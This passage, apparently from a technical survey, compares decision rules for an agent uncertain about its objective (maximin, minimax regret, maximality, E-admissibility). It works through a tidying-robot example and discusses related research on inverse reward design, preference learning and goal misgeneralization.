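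The paper's model has a set of possible states of the world, and acts that give an outcome in each state. For an agent uncertain about its goal, the states are the objectives and the acts are the plans. In these terms, the axioms are:

- **Weak order.** The agent can compare any two plans, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Certainty independence.** Suppose h is a plan with the same value under every objective. The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h.
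- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** If f is at least as good as g under every objective, the agent likes f at least as much as g.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The agent is not indifferent between all plans.

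Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when it ranks plans by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. The sixth axiom makes the set unique.

Expected utility theory uses a stronger independence axiom, in which h can be any plan. This rules out any gain from hedging between equally good plans. Maximin ranks A and B as equally good, since each has a lowest value of 0. A fair coin toss between them is worth 5 under objective 1 and 3 under objective 2, so its lowest value is 3. The toss does better because each plan has value under the objective where the other has none. Under the stronger axiom, if A and B are equally good, then mixing each of them with B must give equally good results. Mixing B with B gives B, so the coin toss could be no better than B.

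The theorem recovers a credal set from preferences the agent already has, so it doesn't determine which set the agent should use. A timid agent might act on a much larger set than its evidence supports.

Whether the axioms describe good reasoning is a separate question. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports laboratory experiments in which people's choices partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem. Explaining the problem more clearly moved their choices towards those that models of ambiguity aversion predict. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang take this as a sign that people endorse such behaviour on reflection. The result is at least evidence that ambiguity aversion is not just confusion.

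### Planning as a game

Maximin is also the solution to a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a plan and an imaginary adversary picks the objective. The agent receives the value of its plan, and the adversary receives the negative of that value.

The agent can do better in this game by randomizing. If the robot chooses A with probability x and B otherwise, the expected value is 10x under objective 1 and 6(1 − x) under objective 2. Raising x improves one and worsens the other, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

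10x = 6(1 − x), which gives x = 0.375.

The mixture is then worth 3.75 under both objectives, compared with 3 for tidying the edges.

Now suppose the adversary has to commit first, by giving objective 1 a weight p. The robot's best reply is worth least at the weight where it switches between A and B, p = 3/8 or 0.375. Both plans are then worth 3.75, and the others are worth less. This is the least favourable weighting. (It matches the robot's own probability of choosing A only because A and B each score 0 under the other's objective.)

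The two calculations give the same answer because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which for this problem is

max_d min_p E_p[d · r] = min_p max_d E_p[d · r],

where d ranges over all plans, including randomized ones, and p over all weightings. The robot's mixture is worth 3.75 under the least favourable weighting, and no plan is worth more under it. A Bayesian with those weights could therefore have chosen the same mixture. The theorem also holds for a smaller credal set. When p must lie between 0.4 and 0.7, the least favourable weight is 0.4, and the best reply is to box everything, for a value of 4.

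This weakens the idea that maximin conflicts with Bayesian reasoning. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that someone who follows Wald's minimax rule always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even if their preferences do not fit that theory. Maximin chooses Plan C, which is not optimal under any weighting, only when the robot cannot randomize.

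A Bayesian with a weight of 0.375 on objective 1 would still be indifferent between A, B and any mixture of them, while only one mixture gives the maximin guarantee. The least favourable weighting is also a poor guide to what the agent believes, because it depends on the available plans. If boxing everything were worth 20 under objective 1, the weight would fall from 0.375 to 6/26, or about 0.23, even though the robot had learned nothing new about the owner.

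The guarantee of 3.75 is an average over the robot's coin toss. On any one afternoon the robot either boxes everything or sorts the papers, and the owner gets 0 if it picks the wrong one. Plan C, tidying the edges, gives 3 every time. The average is the right measure if the scores already reflect how the owner feels about risk. Otherwise, a robot that acts only once may have good reason to prefer C.

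In *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1990) derive the value of a zero-sum game from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and one more, which they call strategic flexibility.

### The zero-point problem

Maximin compares values across objectives, so its choice can depend on where each objective's zero is set. For example, adding 8 to every value under objective 2 can change which plan maximin chooses, even though the order of the plans under that objective and the differences between their values stay the same.

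| Plan | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Lowest value | Objective 2 plus 8 | New lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: box everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B: sort the papers | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| C: tidy the edges | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| D: dust only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| E: box everything carelessly | 9 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 7 |

The choice moves from C to A. Randomizing doesn't avoid the problem, since the best mixture now picks A with probability 0.875 instead of 0.375. An agent that averages over the objectives doesn't change its choice, because the change raises every plan's average by the same amount.

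Human comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so they cannot settle where the zero should be. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that adding such a constant leaves every preference unchanged but can decide whether a policy meets a minimum welfare requirement. If an agent took the feasible set literally and included every shifted copy of each objective, no plan would have a lowest value, and maximin could not rank the plans.

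A large enough shift makes one objective irrelevant. Adding 12 to objective 2 makes its values run from 11 to 18, while those of objective 1 run from 0 to 10. The worst case is always objective 1, so the robot boxes everything. Subtracting 7 instead makes objective 2 always the worst case, so the robot sorts the papers. Puppe and Schlag describe a firm whose profits are always lower in a recession than in a boom, so maximin ignores the boom. They prove that Milnor's axioms, together with certainty independence, single out maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap. Without overlap, a rule that ignores the recession satisfies the same axioms.

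The axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler offer no protection here. Certainty independence ensures that adding 8 to every value under *both* objectives changes nothing, but it doesn't cover a change to one of them. Troffaes assumes a single scale of utility that is the same in every state. This is reasonable when the states are the colours of a ball and the prize is always $100. When the states are rival accounts of what is valuable, someone has to construct the common scale. (Multiplying an objective by a constant causes a separate problem, which "Minimax regret: comparing a plan with the best plan for each objective" covers.)

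### Measuring value against a baseline

The usual repair is to choose a baseline plan with occupancy measure d₀ and maximize the worst-case improvement on it:

max_d min_r (d · r − d₀ · r).

Adding a constant to an objective raises the plan's score and the baseline's score equally, so it cancels out when we subtract one from the other. With dusting (plan D) as the baseline, A's improvements under the two objectives are 8 and −2, B's are −2 and 4, and C's are 1 and 1. C has the best worst case, so the robot tidies the edges regardless of where each objective's zero is set.

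An early use of this idea was in apprenticeship learning, where an agent learns a task by watching an expert. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm matched the expert's average feature values, so the learner's performance stayed close to the expert's, even when the expert performed badly. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire turned the task into a zero-sum game in which the learner maximizes its improvement on the expert while an adversary chooses the feature weights to minimize it. The weights must add up to one and cannot be negative, so the learner knows which features are good.

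The learner's guaranteed improvement over the expert is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the adversary can choose its weights first without changing the outcome, and for any fixed weights the best plan is at least as good as the expert's. The improvement can be positive if some plan scores higher than the expert's on every feature.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator whose three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied that rate, while the new method drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this too, but the new method drove at medium speed and neither collided nor left the road. Much of the gain came from knowing which features were good.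 If the designer is unsure and includes a negated copy of every feature, the guaranteed improvement falls to zero and the learner imitates the expert.

A third version had no expert and maximized the worst-case value. It also drove at medium speed without accidents, but this result depended on where zero was set on each feature's scale. Speed scored between 0.5 and 1, and the other two features scored 0 or 0.5, so the worst case always concerned safety. If speed had scored between −1 and −0.5, it would always have been the worst case, and the same rule would have favoured driving as fast as possible, regardless of collisions.

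In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied worst-case planning to reward functions that people write by hand. They treat the written function, or proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants. A candidate for the true reward function is more probable if an agent following the proxy would score well on it in the environment the designer had in mind. The agent samples reward functions from the resulting posterior and plans for the worst case among them.

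The experiment used "Lavaland", a grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had 5% lava, which the designer had not foreseen. No training map contained lava, so the designer's proxy reward was consistent with any reward for crossing it, and an agent planning for the worst case had a reason to avoid it. In the harder conditions, the worst-case planner had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, but it still entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

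Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the zero-point problem while building this planner. If the designer shifts the features so that one action scores zero, the agent always chooses that action unless another is better under every sampled reward function. They compared three baselines:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The average features from training.** The robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered in the training environment.
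- **All possible routes.** This adjusts for how much reward each sampled function makes available overall.

The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The planner also did better when it took the worst case at each step instead of once for the whole route. This is more cautious because the adversary can change the objective along the way, but different samples can penalize different kinds of terrain, whereas a whole-route worst case needs a single sample that penalizes them all. A robot using this planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. In a follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot also asks the designer questions.

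In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) keep every reward function that explains a set of preference comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value relative to a reference policy. They subtract the reference value because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. With enough data, the chosen policy does nearly as well as any policy whose behaviour the data cover.

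Xu, Kang and colleagues build the caution into the reward model. They train it to fit people's comparisons while giving low scores, relative to a reference policy, to the answers that would be selected using it. On a standard summarization task, they generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest score. The selected summaries beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with an ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with the cautious one.

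The choice of baseline can also determine which plan the robot chooses. If it measures improvement over A, no plan can do better under objective 1, so the best guaranteed improvement is zero and the robot boxes everything. If the baseline is B, it sorts the papers. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a similar result for deciding whom to treat when the effects are uncertain. Its rule keeps the baseline decision for every group in which treatment might either help or harm. Savochkin, in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, gives behavioural foundations for a related procedure, which discards any option that cannot guarantee a certain level of utility relative to a default under every plausible distribution. The theory takes the default as given, but somebody has to choose it for an agent uncertain about its goal. If the default is already best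 under one objective, the other objectives have no influence on the choice of plan.

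## Minimax regret: comparing a plan with the best plan for each objective

Maximin depends on where each objective's zero is set, and measuring improvement over a baseline requires someone to choose the baseline. Minimax regret needs neither, because it compares a plan with the best available plan for each objective. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, credit the idea to Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They define it in three steps:

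1. A plan's regret under one objective is its shortfall from the best plan for that objective: R(d, r) = max_g (g · r) − d · r, with g ranging over all plans.
2. Its maximum regret is the largest of these shortfalls: MR(d) = max_r R(d, r), with r ranging over the set of objectives.
3. The agent chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret: min_d MR(d).

In the study, the best possible score is 10 under objective 1 and 6 under objective 2, which gives the following regrets:

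| Plan | Regret under objective 1 | Regret under objective 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: box everything | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B: sort the papers | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C: tidy the edges | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| D: dust only | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| E: box everything carelessly | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Minimax regret has the robot box everything, whereas maximin would have it tidy the edges. Boxing everything has a maximum regret of 6, so whichever objective is correct, no other plan would have scored more than 6 higher. If the robot can randomize, it does best by choosing A with probability 0.625 and B otherwise, which gives an expected regret of 3.75 under both objectives.

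*Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) defines a plan's worst regret for a credal set as the most the agent could expect to gain by switching to another plan, under any distribution in the set. After the survey of 20 owners, the weight on objective 1 could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.85. A's worst regret is then 2 and C's is 5.5, so under minimax regret the robot boxes everything here too, although maximin would again choose C.

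Computing exact minimax regret for MDPs is NP-hard (see "The cost of computing robust plans"). Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide which questions to ask the user (see "Checking a plan before acting, and when to ask"). There is also a distributionally robust version of minimax regret for training language models (see "Over-conservatism: what worst-case planning gives up").

### Why the rule disagrees with maximin

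Maximin counts every low score against a plan, while minimax regret counts a low score only if another plan would have scored higher under the same objective. Tidying the edges scores 3 under objective 1, and boxing everything scores 0 under objective 2. But the best plan for objective 1, where the owner wants floor space, scores 10, so tidying the edges has a regret of 7 there. Boxing everything has a regret of at most 6 under any objective.

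Maximin and minimax regret differ most when no plan can achieve one of the objectives. Suppose the owner might instead have wanted the robot to let in a visitor, which it cannot do, so every plan scores −50 under this third objective. All the plans now have the same lowest value, so maximin ranks them equally. Their regret under the third objective is zero, so A still has the lowest maximum regret.

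Minimax regret is a form of maximin. If we shift each objective so that its best plan scores zero, each plan's score becomes its regret with a minus sign, so the plan with the best worst case is the one with the smallest maximum regret. Shifting each objective so that its *worst* plan scores zero gives another rule, which Puppe and Schlag call maximin joy. In the study, this rule chooses C, tidying the edges, because it beats the worst plan by at least 3 under both objectives, while boxing everything may beat it by only 1. The choice of baseline can therefore change which plan is chosen. Measuring from the best plan suits an owner who would judge the robot by what it could have achieved.

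In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) consider minimax regret the most natural criterion for agents that have no probabilities to work with. That claim is too strong if nobody knows how to compare a unit of one objective with a unit of another.

### Zero points and scales

Adding 8 to every score under objective 2 moved maximin's choice from C to A, but it doesn't change any plan's regret, because the best plan's score under that objective also rises by 8.

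Multiplying the scores under one objective can change which plan the robot chooses. If every score under objective 2 is 10 times as large, the maximum regrets of A to E become 60, 10, 30, 40 and 70, and the robot sorts the papers. The robot boxes everything if the multiplier is below about 1.17, tidies the edges if it is between 1.17 and 3.33, and sorts the papers if it is higher.

When the agent can randomize, scale affects the two rules in opposite ways. With a multiplier of 10, an agent using minimax regret chooses B with probability 6/7, because mistakes about objective 2 now cause much more regret. Under maximin, it chooses A with probability 6/7, because a small chance of sorting the papers is now enough to score well under objective 2, which leaves objective 1 as the worst case.

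Noisy comparisons can fix the scale of the objectives, because the Bradley–Terry model expresses every objective that fits them in units of the person's noise. This assumes the person's choices are equally noisy whichever objective they hold. Noise-free comparisons and optimal demonstrations don't provide such a unit.

### Putting objectives on a common scale

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* studies ways of rescaling each theory's scores by their spread to give theories "equal say". The table applies three of these methods to the robot's five plans, leaving objective 1 unchanged.

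| Method | What it makes equal across objectives | Multiplier for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The gap between the best and worst plans | 1.43 |
| Max-mean | The gap between the best plan and the average plan | 1.30 |
| Variance | The variance of the plans' scores | 1.62 |

Minimax regret selects C with any of these multipliers. The earlier choice of A depended on the unjustified assumption that a unit of floor space is worth the same as a unit of order.

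Each method also involves a judgement about what matters. Range normalization depends only on the extremes. The philosophers' paper gives the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. Once the two ranges are made equal, lying is as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Maximizing expected value then forbids the lie, even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%. An objective that classes every plan as either "fine" or "forbidden" would have a similar influence on a robot's choice of plan.

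*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on the same methods, finds max-mean the most appealing, on the grounds that an agent's job is to move from a random policy to the best one. However, the average depends on how finely the plans are divided. If the robot lists boxing everything as two plans, one with large boxes and one with small ones, the multiplier falls from 1.30 to exactly 1, and minimax regret selects A again. Duplicates don't affect range normalization.

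One argument for variance is geometric. It treats each objective as a point with one coordinate per plan, so objective 1 is (10, 0, 3, 2, 9). An objective that scores all plans equally has no influence on the decision, and the paper measures an objective's "say" by its distance from the nearest such point. Equal say means equal variance if distance is Euclidean, but equal range if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The argument therefore replaces the choice of scale with a choice of distance, although the paper also has a second argument for variance, based on voting power.

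A more basic objection applies to all three methods. If an owner who cares about floor space cares a great deal, while one who cares about papers would hardly notice the difference, giving them equal say exaggerates the second owner's interests. The paper acknowledges that some theories may have higher stakes than others, and recommends normalizing over all the decisions an agent might face instead of each decision separately. This lets one decision matter more under one theory than under another. It also avoids cycles, in which an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X when offered them in pairs. But the agent then needs to know how each plan compares with everything it might ever be able to do. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can still recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every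 theory the agent takes seriously.

Another approach is to look for something the objectives have in common. Tarsney argues that some moral theories share principles strong enough to support precise comparisons between them. If both kinds of owner would mind a broken lamp equally, for example, the robot could use broken lamps as the unit for valuing both floor space and order. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes giving a dollar the same value under every theory, but notes that this could go wrong for theories that don't care about dollars. A shared unit works only if the objectives value it equally, and only evidence about people can show whether they do.

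### When a rejected plan changes the choice

Suppose the robot notices a sixth plan, F, which is to lay every paper out in perfect order across the floor. It scores −20 for floor space and 12 for the order of the papers. The best possible score under objective 2 rises from 6 to 12, and the maximum regrets change:

| Plan | Without F | With F |
|---|---|---|
| A: box everything | 6 | 12 |
| B: sort the papers | 10 | 10 |
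| C: tidy the edges | 7 | 9 |
| D: dust only | 8 | 10 |
| E: box everything carelessly | 7 | 13 |
| F: cover the floor with papers | – | 30 |

The robot rejects F because it has by far the largest maximum regret, but adding F still changes the robot's choice from A to C. Randomizing reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since adding F still lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.625 to 0.25.

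This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the others. Critics regard the violation as irrational. Adding F gives the robot no information about the owner, so if boxing everything was better than tidying the edges before, it should still be better. The violation also makes the robot easy to manipulate, since anyone who controls its list of plans can change its choice by adding plans it will reject. In practice the list contains every plan the robot can carry out, so a new gripper that made F possible would change how the robot tidied the study, even if the robot never used the gripper.

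Defenders reply that what the agent gives up depends on which plans are available. Without F, boxing everything scores at most 6 below the best plan for objective 2. Adding F raises that gap to 12, so an owner with that objective has twice as much to complain about. If an objective's zero is arbitrary, a score of 0 means little unless we know what other scores were possible.

This reply is separate from the observation that a menu can reveal facts about the world, as when an owner leaves out a label maker. One contributor to the forum discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* could think of no rational-seeming preference that violates the axiom once such information is excluded. That information should change the robot's set of objectives, which any decision rule can take into account. The defence of minimax regret therefore depends on whether the owner minds missed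 opportunities. If they care only about the state of the study when they come home, the critics are right.

Puppe and Schlag's axioms show that maximin fully satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, while minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition. Under that condition, a new plan cannot change the ranking if, for each objective, some existing plan is at least as good. The condition doesn't rule out a change when F is added, because F is better than every other plan under objective 2. But minimax regret gives the same ranking when every plan on the menu is mixed with the same plan h, even if h is worth more under one objective than another. Maximin guarantees this only when h has the same value under every objective. Minimax regret's stronger guarantee is closely related to the fact that moving an objective's zero point doesn't change its ranking.

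Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity. This is consistent with the robot's behaviour, because when it has a single known objective, the plan with the highest score always has the smallest regret, and adding rejected plans does not change the robot's choice.

Averaging over objectives has the same problem if it uses normalized scores, because a new plan can change the range or variance used to normalize them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalization violates the condition unless it makes one objective determine the outcome or sometimes picks a plan that is worse than another on every objective. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which extends variance normalization to agents acting over many steps, gives an example of a violation.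 Measuring improvement over a fixed baseline avoids the problem, because a new plan doesn't change the baseline's value.

### Training against goal misgeneralization

Minimax regret can also guide training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one task, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. The training reward is correct throughout. The uncertainty is about which maze the mouse will face, so the possible mazes correspond to the robot's possible objectives.

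Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of mazes. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a corner-seeking mouse falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may produce such a mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret prevents this. The mouse can see the maze, so a single policy can be best in every maze, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum loses at most 0.01 compared with the best policy under any mixture of mazes.

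The robot in the study is worse off because it cannot observe which objective is correct and no plan has zero regret. When the agent cannot fully observe its situation, the paper's guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much regret is unavoidable.

The experiments used three maze tasks. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The share of training mazes that separated the right goal from the wrong one ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to produce the right goal in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. The regret-based methods used an adversary that kept the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trained the mouse on them again. In the first task, all of these methods produced the right goal at a share of 1%. The most flexible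 adversary also edited mazes to make similar ones. When it had the exact regret instead of an estimate, training with it produced the right goal at every share above zero in all three tasks.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best return in each maze, which the experimenters computed with a graph algorithm. A more realistic estimate used the highest return the mouse had achieved there. In the task with keys and chests, the mouse rarely achieved a high return by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimates were misleading and training with the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. An agent uncertain about its goal would have a similar difficulty whenever it could not find the best plan for each objective.

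Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin, with an adversary that searched for mazes where the mouse's return was lowest. In the first task, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The mouse learned almost nothing from them and performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

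## Maximality and E-admissibility: rules that may leave several plans

Maximin and minimax regret usually settle on one plan, even when the agent has no idea how to weight its objectives. Some other rules only reject plans, and they may leave several in place when the evidence about the goal is thin. For an agent with a credal set of distributions P, three such rules are:

- **Interval dominance** rejects a plan d if some other plan's lowest expected value is higher than d's highest.
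- **Maximality** rejects d if some other plan e has a higher expected value than d under every P in the set.
- **E-admissibility** rejects d unless it is optimal under at least one P in the set, meaning that E_P[d · r] ≥ E_P[e · r] for every available plan e.

The E in E-admissibility stands for expectation. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the rule in the 1970s, and Peter Walley endorsed maximality in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi traces the term "maximal" to Amartya Sen's work on social choice.

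Suppose the robot's credal set contains every weighting of its two objectives. The rules then give these verdicts:

| Plan | Expected value | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: box everything | 0 to 10 | keep | keep | keep |
| B: sort the papers | 0 to 6 | keep | keep | keep |
| C: tidy the edges | 3 | keep | keep | reject |
| D: dust only | 2 | reject | reject | reject |
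| E: box everything carelessly | −1 to 9 | keep | reject | reject |

Interval dominance removes only D, because D is worth 2 and C is certain to be worth 3. It keeps E because E could be worth as much as 9. But E scores 1 less than A under both objectives, so A beats it under every weighting, and maximality rejects it. Interval dominance doesn't remove E because it compares E under its most favourable weighting with A under its least favourable one, although the owner's weighting would be the same for both plans.

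C is better than A when objective 1 has a weight below 0.3, and better than B when the weight is above 0.5. No single plan beats C under every weighting, so maximality keeps it. But E-admissibility rejects C because no weighting makes it the best plan.

Maximality and E-admissibility depend only on differences between plans, so adding 8 to every score under objective 2 doesn't change which plans they leave, although it would stop interval dominance from ruling out D. If every weighting is allowed, multiplying the scores under objective 2 by 10 doesn't either, because it amounts to reweighting the objectives. Neither maximin nor minimax regret has both of these properties. With a narrower credal set, the multiplication can change the result. When the weight on objective 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.7, both rules leave only A with the original scores, but only B after the multiplication.

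### How the rules are related

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible plan is maximal and that every maximal plan survives interval dominance. Maximin's choice is also maximal, because if another plan beat it under every distribution, that plan's lowest value would also be higher. But maximin's choice need not be E-admissible, as C shows.

Troffaes illustrates the differences with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7:

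| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | none |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | all three rules |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | E-admissibility |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | maximality, E-admissibility |

Maximin chooses bet 5, which has the highest guaranteed value. Yet a gambler who takes bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 otherwise can expect 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes takes this as a reason to doubt that bet 5 should count as optimal. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option in this way. Some distribution in the set makes that option best, and under that distribution a mixture's expected value is an average of values no higher than the option's own.

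Under all three rules, shrinking the credal set can only remove survivors. Maximin works differently, replacing one choice with another as the set shrinks. Interval dominance is the cheapest of the three to apply. For n plans it needs 2n lowest and highest expected values, while maximality needs a lowest expected difference for each of n² − n ordered pairs. Since interval dominance never removes a plan that the other rules would keep, an agent can use it as a quick first filter. ("The cost of computing robust plans" covers listing every surviving policy.)

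### Comparing pairs or the whole menu

Maximality compares plans two at a time, and Levi argues that this discards information. In Levi's example, an agent with no idea which of two hypotheses is true can decline to bet or take one of two gambles. G₁ pays $55 under the first hypothesis and loses $45 under the second, and G₂ does the reverse. Under any weighting of the hypotheses, at least one gamble has an expected value of $5 or more, so declining is never best. If each gamble instead wins $45 and loses $55, both have an expected value of −$5 under equal weights, so declining is best under that weighting. E-admissibility rejects declining in the first case and allows it in the second. Maximality allows it in both, because neither gamble beats declining under every weighting.

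Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers it a drawback that E-admissibility depends on the whole menu. The robot may choose C when the only alternative is A, or when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. This looks inconsistent if every permitted plan must be at least as good as the others. Levi replies that permitting a plan means only that it is best under some distribution the agent takes seriously, not that it is at least as good as the others.

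Mogensen also credits maximality with permitting the ambiguity aversion that Ellsberg described. However, each of Ellsberg's choices is between two bets, and maximality and E-admissibility always permit the same choices when there are only two options.

### When the two rules coincide

The rules also agree if the agent can mix its plans and the credal set is closed and convex. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, credit this result to Walley and prove it again. One half of the result is immediate. If a plan is optimal under some P, no plan beats it under that P, so none beats it under every P.

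For the other half, suppose that d is maximal, and write the advantage of a plan e over d as

Δ(e, P) = E_P[(e − d) · r].

1. No plan beats d under every distribution, so the smallest value of Δ(e, P) over P is at most 0 for each e. Hence max_e min_P Δ(e, P) ≤ 0.
2. Δ is linear in e and in P, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. The minimax theorem therefore lets us swap the order, which gives min_P max_e Δ(e, P) ≤ 0.
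3. Because the credal set is closed, it contains a distribution P\* that attains this minimum. No plan has a positive advantage over d under P\*, so d is optimal there and is E-admissible.

In the study, the mixture of A and B that maximin selects is worth 3.75 under both objectives and beats C under every weighting. Maximality therefore rules out C too once the robot can randomize.

Walley thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available, but Levi considers such cases the exception. If every mixture were always available, nobody would face a choice between just two options. For an agent planning in an MDP, Walley's assumption is usually the better one, because the agent can easily randomize over policies. Maximality and E-admissibility can still permit different plans when users want predictable behaviour or give the agent a short list to choose from.

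The credal set also has to be closed, as a counterexample by Schervish and colleagues shows. If its three states are treated as objectives, f₁ scores 0.2 under each, f₂ scores (1, 0, 0) and g scores (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). At the weighting (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), all three plans are worth 0.2. The credal set excludes this point, which lies on its boundary, and the part of the boundary on one side of it. Under every weighting in the set, f₁ or f₂ is better than g, so g is not E-admissible. Yet no single mixture of f₁ and f₂ beats g under all of these weightings, so g is maximal.

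Sets like this arise from strict judgements, such as "the probability is below 0.4". An agent that includes the boundary of its credal set avoids the problem.

### Axioms for each rule

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) works out which general principles lead to each rule. It treats a rule as a choice function, which takes any finite menu and returns the options it doesn't reject. Both rules satisfy a group of conditions that De Bock calls Archimedean. Roughly, adding the same gain to every option doesn't change which ones are rejected, a sure gain is worth having, and a combination of worthwhile gains is worthwhile. Also, if one option is strictly better than another, it remains better after its payoff is reduced by some small enough amount.

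One further axiom then singles out each rule:

- **Mixing.** If the agent would reject a plan once mixtures of the others joined the menu, it already rejects the plan without them. This gives E-admissibility.
- **Binariness.** The agent keeps a plan exactly when it would keep it in a two-way choice against each alternative. This gives maximality.

An agent that satisfies the Archimedean conditions and both the mixing and binariness axioms maximizes expected value under a single distribution. Anyone using several distributions therefore has to give up one of these two axioms. In the study, mixing requires the robot to reject C, while binariness requires it to keep C.

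Mixing seems the better one to keep if the robot can randomize, since C is then worse than something the robot could do. If it can't randomize, the case is less clear, because the robot can't carry out the mixture that beats C.

### Do the rules permit too much?

When the credal set is wide, both rules can permit plans that have almost nothing in common. If every weighting is allowed, the robot may box everything or sort the papers. An agent trained in the bare room may take either route in the carpeted room, because each is best under one of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations.

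Mogensen takes the problem to its limit by comparing two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the nets achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. It seems obvious which charity does more good, but Mogensen argues as follows:

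1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is too poor to justify one probability distribution, so a rational donor should have a set of them.
3. The set should be wide enough to include at least one distribution under which Make-A-Wish does more good.
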